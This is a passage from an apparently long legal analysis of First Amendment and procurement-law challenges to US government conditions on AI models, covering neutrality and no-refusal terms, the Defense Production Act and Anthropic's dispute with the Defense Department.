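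Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., filed their own suit in the same court on 10 June 2026. States can challenge a rule for contractors because they are sometimes contractors themselves (Law360, *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal*). They argue that contractors have to work out for themselves which activities the government may penalise (Miller, 2026, *Lawsuit targets Trump administration’s anti-DEI federal contract policies*). In July they asked the court to set aside the steps agencies had taken to carry out the order (Law360, *States Seek Win Over Trump Admin In DEI Contracts Dispute*). The government wants the case dismissed and argues that the order rests on well-settled law (Law360, *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO*). The suit was still pending in mid-October, and Abelson's narrow reading of the order will make it harder for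 the states to win on the argument that contractors are left to guess.

### What carries over to AI terms

The argument that won most of these cases for the government won't work for a neutrality condition. Kelly and Diaz could say that the certification took nothing away because it prohibited only what the law already did. No federal law forbids a company to sell a model that blames systemic racism for the gap in home ownership, or one that denies systemic racism exists. A developer that accepts the condition therefore gives up something it was free to do, and a court would have to ask whether the condition extends beyond the contract. Diaz never asked that about the certification.

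The government is in a stronger position on that question than it was in the diversity cases, because an agency that buys a model is paying for the model's output. A contractor's hiring and mentoring schemes are its own affairs, and an agency that buys office furniture from it receives no part of them.

This makes Abelson's apparent approach to the 2026 order attractive for AI terms. A judge could hold that the neutrality condition covers only the model the agency receives, so a developer could comply by using a system prompt or a separate government version. The wording of Trump's order and of the Department of Energy's clause allows that reading. A developer that challenged the order early would then probably lose its motion, but the ruling would protect its commercial model.

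Government lawyers' concessions can help in the same way. Diaz relied on the answer about email signatures to define the order's scope. A developer's lawyer would want to ask in open court whether an agency may reject a compliant government version of a model because the public version still takes sides. A yes would support a claim under *AOSI*, and a no would help the developer nearly as much as winning.

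Evidence of political motive may help a challenge to the AI order less than its critics expect. Diaz refused to "read subtext into the Provision's text", and a court that followed him might disregard the president's remark about "woke Marxist lunacy" for the same reason. But developers need such evidence less than the diversity officers did, because Trump wrote his disapproval of DEI, "transgenderism" and systemic racism into the AI order itself. A challenger can therefore argue viewpoint discrimination from the order's text alone.

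The Fourth Circuit's ruling also shows that a developer arguing vagueness would do better to challenge the contract clause it has to sign than Executive Order 14319. Diaz accepted that the phrase "equity-related" was loose but held that this didn't matter because the president was addressing his own subordinates and asking nothing of the plaintiffs. Executive Order 14319 is also addressed to agencies.

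### Standing and ripeness

Nobody appears to have sued over Executive Order 14319, although a protest over a single purchase could go unnoticed because courts often seal the filings. A challenger would first need *standing*, which means showing an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The diversity cases show fairly clearly who has standing.

Kelly wrote that the certification gave recipients a "lose-lose-lose choice", a phrase Diaz adopted. They could change their programmes, sign and risk a false certification, or give up the money. A developer that sells to agencies faces nearly the same choice. It can change its model, promise neutrality and risk a fraud claim, or stop selling. The order requires the terms in every new LLM contract, so the developer needn't wait for a penalty before suing. Courts also relax the injury requirement in free speech cases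 if a plaintiff reasonably censors itself out of fear.

But the plaintiff has to be holding back speech because of the condition. A developer that already trains its model not to take sides loses little under the neutrality condition. To show an injury, it would have to tell the court that it wants its model to favour a view that the condition forbids, which could put off its other customers. Most large developers advertise their models as neutral. The ideal plaintiff is a company with an openly political model and real prospects of federal business, and there may not be one. A developer could instead object to the cost of annual bias testing, or claim that officials might find its model biased even when it answers accurately or declines to take a side. Those injuries are easier to admit to, but the cost of testing isn't a speech injury, and the risk of a wrong finding depends on what officials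 do.

Vendors can sue over terms in their own contracts, though the opinions at stake are usually the developer's. A developer that supplies a vendor under the Department of Energy's clause has a better claim than most subcontractors, because the vendor must pass the clause down to it. Users would struggle to prove that the government caused a change in their chatbot. States could sue as contractors over diversity terms, but few sell language models.

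Internal government instructions are almost impossible to challenge. Kelly found that the plaintiffs had no standing to contest an order for agencies to list grantees that did DEI work, and Diaz found the same for a report to the president on deterring illegal DEI. Neither required anything of the plaintiffs, and the consequences they feared depended on several further decisions. If Vought asked agencies to list models they considered "woke", a listed developer would probably have to wait until an agency acted on the list before suing. A disclosure condition is different because it requires the developer itself to hand over documents.

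*Ripeness* concerns when someone may sue. The government argued in the Fourth Circuit that contractors should wait for a particular termination before suing. Diaz rejected this because the orders left agencies "little discretion" and several had already acted on them. Judge Allison Rushing joined all of his opinion except the part on standing for these claims. A court might also be less receptive to an early challenge if an order gave officials more discretion. In *DSCC v. Trump* (July 2026), the D.C. Circuit left in place an executive order on elections because the challenge was probably unripe, even though the Democratic Party committees that sued had raised "serious questions" about what might follow.

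Trump's AI order falls between these two. He made the terms compulsory but left their content to Vought, whose memo is flexible. A suit filed the day Trump signed the order would probably have been too early, but one over the Department of Energy's clause should be ripe once the clause appears in a solicitation that a developer wants to answer.

### Attacking the terms as written

A plaintiff with standing and a ripe claim must still decide whether to bring a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down the rule itself. In free speech cases, such a challenge succeeds only if the rule has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones. Diaz, quoting *Finley*, called striking down a rule on its face "strong medicine". Courts have rarely done so for other contract terms either. In April 2026, the Eleventh Circuit in *Associated Builders v. GSA*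 rejected construction associations' facial challenge to an executive order on labour agreements with unions. Vought had kept that order in force.

Agencies can legitimately apply a neutrality condition to many systems, such as their public chatbots and coding tools. The challenger would need evidence that agencies often use the condition to control commercial models, and there is little. *Rhode Island Latino Arts* shows that a court can strike down a policy before anyone has lost a grant under it, but that policy was openly one-sided, unlike the Department of Energy's clause. A challenge to an agency's refusal of one model has better prospects, if the developer can find a court able to hear it.

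### The Court of Federal Claims

The Tucker Act may make that difficult. It gives the Court of Federal Claims power to hear contract claims against the United States, and district courts can't hear such claims for more than $10,000. To decide whether a claim is really contractual, judges generally look at the source of the right the plaintiff relies on and the kind of relief the plaintiff seeks.

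The Supreme Court increased this obstacle in 2025 by indicating in two emergency orders that disputes over cancelled grants probably belong in the claims court. Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote in the second, *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. She thought the claims court should hear challenges to the terminations, but a district court could hear a challenge to the guidance behind them. Under her distinction, an AI developer could contest Vought's memo or a standard clause in a district court, but a demand to restore a cancelled contract would go to the claims court.

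That court can award money for a breach, but it can't hear a First Amendment claim on its own, because the amendment doesn't entitle anyone to payment. So a developer could sue early, be told by a judge to wait for enforcement, and then find that its case has become a contract dispute. Diaz assumed that contractors could bring their objections later, but the Tucker Act makes that less certain than he implied.

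In *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let University of California researchers pursue a free speech claim over terminated grants in a district court, reasoning that the right came from the Constitution and not from the grant. A developer could make the same argument if it asked the court for an order against the neutrality condition rather than for payment. Its position would be weaker if it also asked for its decommissioning costs.

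A company that objects before the award can file a **bid protest**, a challenge to the terms of a solicitation or to the choice of winner. The claims court hears these under a separate part of the Tucker Act. It can block an award, and it can probably consider a constitutional objection, because its standard for reviewing procurement decisions covers violations of constitutional rights. Bidders must generally object to an obvious defect in a solicitation before the deadline for bids, so a developer that first complains about the neutrality condition after losing the bid has probably waited too long.

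Bid protests are also of little use to a developer that sells through other companies. In August 2025 the full Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the claims court, ruled against Percipient.ai, a company that wanted to supply AI software for a military mapping project but hadn't bid for the main contract. The judges held that only an actual or prospective bidder may protest. A developer whose model reaches agencies through Palantir's platform would therefore depend on Palantir to object, and Palantir might switch to another model instead.

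### Suing a customer

The organisations that fought the diversity terms were mostly nonprofits, professional associations and governments. Large commercial contractors had as much at stake, but in the Fourth Circuit case private employers took part only as a group that filed a supporting brief. AI developers have similar reasons for caution, because a company that sues over one clause still needs the government's goodwill for its other contracts, security approvals and export licences. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that Anthropic's loss in the D.C. Circuit could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Defense Department.

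Lobbying has also worked better. Companies and their associations used comments to get GSA to drop the no-refusal sentence and most of the neutrality condition. This cost far less than a lawsuit, and they didn't have to defend any model's politics in public. A trade association could sue for its members, as the builders did, and spare them some of the exposure, but it would still need to show that at least one member has an injury. The Business Software Alliance is an obvious candidate, but it didn't ask GSA to abandon the principles. The Department of Energy's clause is more likely to reach a court through a company that has already lost a contract under it and has little goodwill to protect.

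## Compelled speech: when a developer must build in a message it rejects

A developer that thinks discrimination explains most of the gap in home ownership could object to a neutrality condition in two ways. It could say that the government is suppressing its opinion, or that the government is making it build a model that argues for explanations it considers false. The second objection is about compelled speech, which is expression that a private person is forced to produce or carry. The First Amendment protects people from compelled speech as well as from censorship, but the Supreme Court applies different rules to different kinds of compulsion, so whether the objection succeeds may depend on the contract term.

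### Saying, carrying and creating a message

The simplest form of compelled speech is an order to say something. In 1942 West Virginia's board of education ordered pupils to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. Jehovah's Witnesses regard the salute as worship of an image, and schools expelled their children for refusing. The Supreme Court struck down the order in *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), three years after it upheld a similar one. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that "no official, high or petty, can prescribe what shall be orthodox" in matters of opinion.

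George Maynard, another Jehovah's Witness, spent 15 days in jail after covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his New Hampshire licence plates. The law didn't require him to say anything, but in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Court held that the state couldn't make him display its ideological message on his own car. It did so even though, as Justice William Rehnquist pointed out in dissent, few people would have taken the motto for Maynard's personal creed.

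A government can also compel speech by making a speaker include other people's messages. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. *Hurley* (1995) extended that protection to a parade. Massachusetts courts had ordered the veterans who ran Boston's St Patrick's Day parade to admit a gay, lesbian and bisexual group marching under its own banner, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The veterans had let in almost everyone else and had no single theme, but Justice David Souter wrote that a speaker doesn't need a narrow message to have First Amendment protection, which helps a developer whose model covers almost every subject.

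In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court considered whether a state could require someone to create something new. Lorie Smith, a designer in Colorado, planned to make wedding websites but not for same-sex couples. She sued before the state had enforced its anti-discrimination law against her, and won by six votes to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch called the websites "pure speech" because they would contain her original words and artwork. He held that Colorado couldn't make her create websites celebrating marriages she rejected, even though customers would be paying her for the work.

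Courts are much more lenient when a government makes a business disclose facts about what it sells, as food companies do on their labels.

### Military recruiters at law schools

The main limit on these rulings comes from *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Many law schools kept military recruiters away because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress responded with a law under which a university could lose federal money if any part of it gave the military worse access to students than other employers got. FAIR, an association of law schools, argued that the law made its members host and help spread a message they opposed.

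The Court ruled 8–0 against FAIR. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the law regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech. The schools did have to send emails and post notices giving the time and place of a recruiter's visit, but he considered this incidental to providing access and nothing like a compelled pledge. He added that students wouldn't assume a school agreed with its visitors, and that the schools could still denounce the military's policy.

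Roberts also denied that turning recruiters away was a message in itself. Someone who saw an interview off campus couldn't tell whether the school disapproved of the army or had run out of rooms. The exclusion conveyed a message only when the school explained it. He also reasoned that because Congress could have ordered the schools to admit recruiters, it could make admitting them a condition of funding.

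An any-lawful-use term is similar to the law in *FAIR*. The developer gives up its power to forbid certain uses, but the agency is the one using the model, and the developer does not have to write anything. It can still publish its reasons for thinking those uses wrong. The developer therefore has a weak compelled speech claim against such a term, unless the agency also demands that the model itself stop refusing.

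### Özden's argument from *303 Creative*

*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, which Doğa Özden wrote as a third-year law student at Cornell, gives the fullest argument that such a demand is compelled speech. In its suit against the Defense Department, Anthropic relied mainly on a claim of retaliation. Özden thinks Anthropic could also have argued that the department was trying to make it create a work expressing values it rejects, as Colorado would have made Smith do.

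Özden sees expression at three points in the making of a Claude model. Anthropic's staff write the constitution, a document of about 30,000 words. They then train the model on it, judging, for example, whether it refuses too often and when to stop training before it becomes preachy. The model then answers users. Özden bases his claim on the writing and the training, and leaves open whether the answers are Anthropic's speech. He treats the model's weights as the finished work, which carries the constitution's values much as HTML code carries a website's content.

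Özden prefers this theory to one that protects only a model's outputs because the government could evade the narrower protection. It could make a developer retrain a model and hand over the weights, then run the model on government computers. The outputs would no longer be the developer's speech, so the developer would have no claim, even though the government had made it build what Özden calls a propaganda bot.

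Five advocacy groups, including FIRE, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, drew on both theories when they supported Anthropic in court in June 2026. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026) describes the safeguards in Claude as choices that people at Anthropic made. The groups rely on *Barnette* to argue that the government compels Anthropic's own speech if it makes Claude express ideas the company rejects.

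Özden's claim that Anthropic could have satisfied the Pentagon only by rewriting Claude's constitution is doubtful. He relies on a television interview in which Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, objected to "a different policy preference that is baked into the model". The remark is better evidence of what annoyed Michael than of what Anthropic would have had to do. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought it more likely that the department wanted the existing model without the limits in the usage policy. Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits on a delivered Claude Gov model also suggests that the company might not have had to build anything new. Özden's compelled-speech argument may still work against terms that do require a changed model.

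### Is a general-purpose model like a wedding website?

Smith's case was easier than a developer's would be because Colorado had agreed, before any judge ruled, that her websites would be expressive. The Court never had to decide what makes a commercial product expressive. The government would not concede that an LLM is expressive, so a developer would have to prove it with evidence about how it trains its models.

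Smith's websites were also custom work, which Özden contrasts with pre-packaged websites. A model that a developer sells to millions of customers looks more like a pre-packaged product. A separate government version is closer to a commission, since the developer makes it to one client's wishes. So the developer's analogy to Smith is stronger when an agency demands its own version than when the agency buys the standard product and adds a system prompt.

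A harder problem for Özden is that nobody can read a developer's values in a model's weights. Visitors to one of Smith's websites see her words, but people discover a model's values only by talking to it. His theory is meant to avoid the question of whose speech the outputs are, yet the weights communicate nothing to anyone until they produce outputs. A developer could answer that the public can read its constitution and knows that the model follows it. But then the developer is communicating its values through the constitution, and the government hasn't asked it to change any of the published text.

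That doesn't defeat the claim when the contested behaviour is specific and intended, as with the developer that trains its model not to take sides on abortion. Users can recognise that neutrality as a choice. If an agency ordered the developer to make a version that condemns abortion, it would be requiring an expressive work in much the same sense as in *303 Creative*. The claim is much weaker for a model's general caution or politeness.

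Özden concedes that his theory could reach too far, and he limits it in a way that helps sort the contract terms. He imagines a company whose bodyguard robots sometimes kill innocent people. On his theory, a law against *training* a robot to kill would face strict scrutiny because it would regulate the values the company builds in. A law that only prohibited robots from killing would not face strict scrutiny, because the company could comply without retraining, by adding a filter or a mechanical safety device. If retraining were the only way to comply, he would apply the intermediate test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning draft cards. Under that test, a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and burden speech no more than necessary.

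By this measure, the executive order is more vulnerable than the no-refusal sentence in GSA's March draft. Under the order, developers shall not "intentionally encode" certain judgments, which is a rule about what they put into a model. The GSA sentence covered what the system must not do, and GSA said it required no retraining. The Department of Energy's clause falls between the two because a contractor can correct a biased model by adjusting its configuration, if that works.

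But Özden's limit has a weakness too, because an official who wants to change a developer's message can always write the rule in terms of results. A rule that no model shall produce text favourable to diversity programmes doesn't mention training, but it still regulates opinions. The subject of a rule should therefore matter at least as much as the method of compliance.

Even if a developer wins on all of these points, the legal test is uncertain. Gorsuch never said that he was applying strict scrutiny, and he wrote as if a government may not compel speech of this kind at all. Özden assumes that strict scrutiny still applied. If the Constitution bans such compulsion outright, the government could not argue that a compelling military need justified the demand.

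### Neutrality as a duty to present the other side

A neutrality condition doesn't usually require the developer to use particular words. The Department of Energy's clause forbids a model to favour a viewpoint by default, and the developer can comply by having the model either present several views or decline to choose. The pupils in *Barnette* had no such option, because they had to recite the official words.

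The closer comparison is *Tornillo*, in which the newspaper had to print a reply against its will. A developer that had to train its model to give explanations it considers false would be in a similar position, and arguably a worse one, since the newspaper didn't have to write the reply. If the developer chose abstention instead, its silence would be compelled, which courts treat as seriously as compelled speech. A law that imposed the condition on every developer would therefore be hard to defend. Under a contract, the outcome depends on whether the condition applies to more than the copy the agency buys.

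### Is a refusal a message?

A no-refusal condition makes a model do tasks it would otherwise refuse, so whether the condition compels speech depends on whether refusing would have expressed a message. A refusal can be expressive, as when the pupils in *Barnette* would not salute the flag. But in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, Chief Justice Roberts found no message in law schools' refusal to host military recruiters, because an observer needed an explanation to understand the refusal.

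Models usually explain their refusals. When one declines to write a one-sided brief on abortion and says that it doesn't take sides, the user can understand the position without further explanation. A bare error message, or a filter that silently blocks a name, is more like the recruiter who interviews students off campus, because an observer would need an explanation to know the reason.

The reason for the refusal matters too. The law firm Baker Botts points out that developers build in many refusals because they have found subjects on which the model can't answer reliably. Such a refusal is a judgment about quality, like a maximum load printed on a ladder. Forcing the model to answer anyway may be foolish, and Baker Botts notes that it might cause the contractor to breach the same clause's requirement for truthful outputs. But it doesn't obviously make the developer express an opinion.

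The advocacy groups blur the difference between compelled speech and compelled conduct. In one of their examples, the military has Claude study intelligence, choose targets and weapons, and launch missile strikes without human involvement. Anthropic objects that present models can't do this reliably and that mistakes could kill soldiers and civilians. That objection is serious, but it concerns what the system would do, and a command that fires a missile isn't speech merely because software wrote it. In another example, the Pentagon has Anthropic remove a safeguard against searching social media for critics of the government and unmasking the anonymous ones. FIRE et al. call this compelled silence, but Anthropic would remain free to condemn such surveillance, just as the law schools in Rumsfeld v. FAIR could condemn the military's policy. The government's critics would have the strongest free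 speech complaint.

A no-refusal condition therefore compels speech in some applications but not others. It comes closest to compelling speech when an agency wants the model to argue or give an opinion on a subject where the developer has deliberately chosen to have it abstain. *FAIR* is the better guide to a request to sort satellite images.

### Declining the contract

The people who won the compelled speech cases faced punishment. Pupils were expelled, Maynard went to jail, and Smith expected penalties if she turned away a couple. But a developer that dislikes a contract term can decline the contract. Tuccille (2026), in *The Federal Government's Crusade Against Anthropic Raises First Amendment Concerns*, notes that Barrett Firearms won't sell to agencies in places that bar civilians from owning its large-calibre guns, and that Home Depot long avoided federal business because it didn't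 want the paperwork.

A developer's freedom to decline the contract weakens its compelled-speech claim but doesn't defeat it. In *AOSI*, the case about the pledge against prostitution, Roberts said the pledge would plainly be unconstitutional as a direct order, then asked whether the government could still make it a condition of funding. An AI developer would have to show both that the government couldn't order the change directly, relying on *303 Creative* or *Tornillo*, and that the condition controls its speech outside the contract, relying on *AOSI*.

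At the second stage, a demand about the agency's own copy of the model almost certainly isn't compulsion. A designer who accepts a fee to write what a client wants hasn't spoken against her will. That reasoning doesn't apply to a demand to rebuild the model the developer sells to everyone.

A company already working for the government has less freedom than a new bidder. Baker Botts explains that the March plan would have given firms on GSA's main schedule 60 days to accept the new clause or lose their place. They could still have refused, but a company that has built its business around those sales can't do so as easily as Home Depot did.

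### System cards, system prompts and bias scores

A separate line of cases governs conditions that require disclosure. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let the state require him to add that fact. A government may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Appeals courts have since accepted other purposes, such as informing consumers about health.

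In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court limited that leniency. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which existed to discourage abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services including abortion. The Court ruled five to four that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice wasn't about the centres' own services and abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to state that they had no licence. Although this was a fact about the centres themselves, the Court found the requirement unjustified and too burdensome, partly because an advertisement might have to carry the statement in as many as 13 languages.

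Most of what Vought told agencies to collect is easy to defend against a compelled-speech challenge. A developer has already written its system card, usually for the public, so handing it to a buyer requires no new statement. Some cards contain opinions, such as a judgment that a risk is low, but these are the developer's own, and the buyer does not publish them in the developer's name.

A system prompt may be highly opinionated, for example by telling a model to treat discrimination as the main cause of the housing gap. But the prompt's wording is a fact, and revealing it doesn't require the developer to endorse anything it hasn't already written. In *NIFLA*, by contrast, the state wrote the required statement. The developer's more substantial concern is commercial secrecy, which confidentiality terms can address. GSA's March draft also gave contractors 30 days after an award to reveal,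 among other things, their training methods and whether they had modified a model to satisfy foreign regulation. Those disclosures are factual too, though they may be valuable to competitors.

Bias evaluations are harder because calling a model biased is a judgement as well as a measurement. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar problem in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court held that *Zauderer*'s lenient test didn't apply and that the reporting duties were probably unconstitutional, because a company that explains whether and how it treats a post as extremist is taking a position on a contested question.

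An agency can avoid most of this difficulty by requiring the developer to report only a test result, such as "The model scored 82 on the department's test", which is a fact even if the test is bad. Requiring the statement "The model has an ideological bias" would commit the developer to the department's view of what is neutral. A developer should be able to report the score and add that it disagrees with the method. A contract that barred the developer from disagreeing, or made it publish the department's conclusion as its own, would look much more like the notice in *NIFLA*. A compelled speech challenge to a disclosure condition will probably fail if the developer only has to answer a customer's questions in confidence.

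### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

For a few days in February 2026, the government threatened Anthropic with outright compulsion. Defense Secretary Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials said they might invoke the Defense Production Act and use the company's software anyway if it did not accept their terms by Friday. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

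Congress passed the Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Rozenshtein distinguishes several powers that Title I gives the president over private companies. The president can require a company to fill a government order before its other orders, and agencies use this power regularly. He can also require a capable company to accept a contract, and can "allocate" materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War but has barely used the allocation power since. Disobeying an order under Title I is a crime.

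Other parts of the Act are milder. Title III lets the president offer loans and purchase commitments to expand production (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). President Biden used the information-gathering power in Title VII to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests, under an executive order since rescinded. Developers couldn't avoid this requirement by giving up federal sales, as they could with a disclosure condition in a federal contract.

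Whether Title I could require a changed model depends on what counts as an existing product. If the department only wanted Claude without the limits in the usage policy, it could argue that it was ordering the same model on different conditions, which the allocation power seems to allow. Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product to anyone. Under the Act's regulations, a company may normally reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

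An order to retrain Claude would have less support in the Defense Production Act. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has noted that some agencies think they can require companies to accept contracts for things the companies don't ordinarily make, but he finds no clear statement of that power in the text. The government could point out that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology. But courts are wary of finding sweeping powers in ambiguous laws, and in 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to use a different, vaguer statute to make Apple help unlock an iPhone. Rozenshtein considers the Act a firmer basis than that statute, but still an uncertain one for forced retraining.

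The same distinction matters for the First Amendment. An order that only set aside the usage policy would resemble *FAIR*, because the company would have to provide access but could still criticise how the military used the model. Roberts was especially deferential in that case because Congress was exercising its power to raise armies, and government lawyers would ask for the same deference.

An order to retrain would give Anthropic a much better claim than any contract term could, because the government could no longer say that the company had agreed to the work or could turn down the money. Letting Anthropic build a separate version for the government would not solve the problem. A separate version helps the government under *AOSI* because it leaves the developer's other products alone, but under *303 Creative* that version is itself what the developer is being made to create. Smith didn't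 have to show that Colorado would alter her other websites. Anthropic would still have to persuade a court that training is expressive, a question Rozenshtein calls genuinely unsettled.

He also observes that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. A company that gives in to a threat never gets a ruling, whereas one that received a formal order would probably comply under protest, to avoid prosecution, and ask a judge to suspend the order within days.

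The power may soon lapse or change. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. It was part of a temporary spending measure that became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would renew the Act for five years but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so that limit might not have stopped an order to Anthropic.

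### Ordering a tool

For both contracts and compulsory orders, the government could reply that it is ordering a tool, and that specifying how a tool works doesn't regulate speech. The army can require a truck that starts in the cold even if the manufacturer opposes winter warfare. On this view, software that analyses intelligence is equipment, and a refusal is a fault in the equipment. Colorado lost when it made a similar argument that Smith's websites were a commercial product, but it had already conceded that they were expressive.

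Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) argue in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that forcing a company to supply an AI system is very different from forcing it to remove the controls built into that system. They say that training shapes how the whole model behaves, so removing its safety features produces a different system, not the same one with fewer restrictions. This is a good argument against reading the Defense Production Act broadly. It is weaker as a First Amendment argument, because a change can produce a different product without involving speech, as removing a truck's brakes would. Lee and colleagues also describe Amodei's doubts about autonomous weapons as an engineering assessment, which helps the government's case that the subject is engineering rather than speech.

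The reply is therefore strong where the developer's objection is about reliability, weaker where it is moral, as with mass surveillance, and weakest for the neutrality condition. A buyer who complains that a model blames racism for the housing gap is objecting to an opinion, not to a mechanical fault like a truck that won't start. The government can't easily describe a model's judgments as "partisan or ideological", as the executive order does, and also treat them as mere mechanical properties.

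## Punishing a supplier for its stance: the two Anthropic rulings

In early 2026, after Anthropic refused a contract term allowing any lawful use of its AI models, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security. These measures went far beyond the lost contract that a developer expects when it rejects a term. Anthropic brought retaliation claims in two courts, arguing that officials were punishing it for what it had said about military uses of AI. A district judge in San Francisco agreed in August, but an appeals court in Washington disagreed four weeks later.

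### Two contractors and a schoolteacher

The Supreme Court first protected independent contractors from retaliation for their speech in 1996. Keen Umbehr, who hauled rubbish for Wabaunsee County in Kansas, had criticised the county commissioners in print and at their meetings over landfill fees and other issues. The commissioners ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, seven justices held that a contractor, like a public employee, may sue if the government ends his contract because he spoke on a matter of public concern.

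The Court decided *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* on the same day. Northlake, a city in Illinois, kept a list of towing companies and called them in turn. It took O'Hare off the list after the owner refused to give money to the mayor's re-election campaign and instead put up posters for the mayor's opponent. The same seven justices let the company sue, because a city generally can't require its contractors to support it politically. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented in both cases. He argued that American officials had always rewarded their friends and passed over their opponents.

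Courts usually decide claims like Umbehr's with the balancing test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). An Illinois school board fired Marvin Pickering, a teacher, after he wrote to a newspaper about how it raised and spent money. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in speaking on a public question against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently, and ruled for him. A government that drops a contractor can win by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that the speech disrupted its work enough to outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking.

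These cases leave an agency free to drop a supplier whose product it dislikes or whose terms it can't accept. If it drops the supplier over what the supplier said in a newspaper article, a court applies the *Pickering* balance, which gives the agency some leeway because employers and customers need to work with people they can rely on. That reason doesn't apply when officials use powers no customer has, such as forbidding other companies to deal with the supplier.

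In *Umbehr*, the Supreme Court left open whether a bidder with no existing government relationship can bring such a claim. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, has applied the same framework to officials who refused to award new contracts. A developer that has never sold to the government may have a harder time with such a claim in other circuits.

### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

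Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company had heard only praise for Claude's performance from its government customers, apart from the dispute over usage limits.

That argument began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every limit and permit Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained in emails that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. He also thought AI had made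 possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December until 4 March. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, described the private talks as consistently respectful. The two sides were less polite in public. On 9 January Hegseth issued the memorandum that put the any-lawful-use term into the department's AI contracts, under a heading that dismissed "Utopian Idealism". Amodei published a long essay that month calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave the *New York Times* an interview on the subject in February. Newspapers also reported on the dispute, citing unnamed sources.

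Anthropic and the department also disagreed over a military operation abroad, after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

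When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

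### The orders of February and March

Trump posted his response on social media the next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition.

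A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered his department to designate it a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. This was a secondary boycott, which pressures a company's business partners to stop dealing with it. As written, the order would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

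Agencies obeyed quickly. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its government AI platform, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced they were ending all use.

The paperwork for the designation came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

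Hegseth had used two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court. They have similar purposes, but Congress worded them differently and assigned challenges to different courts.

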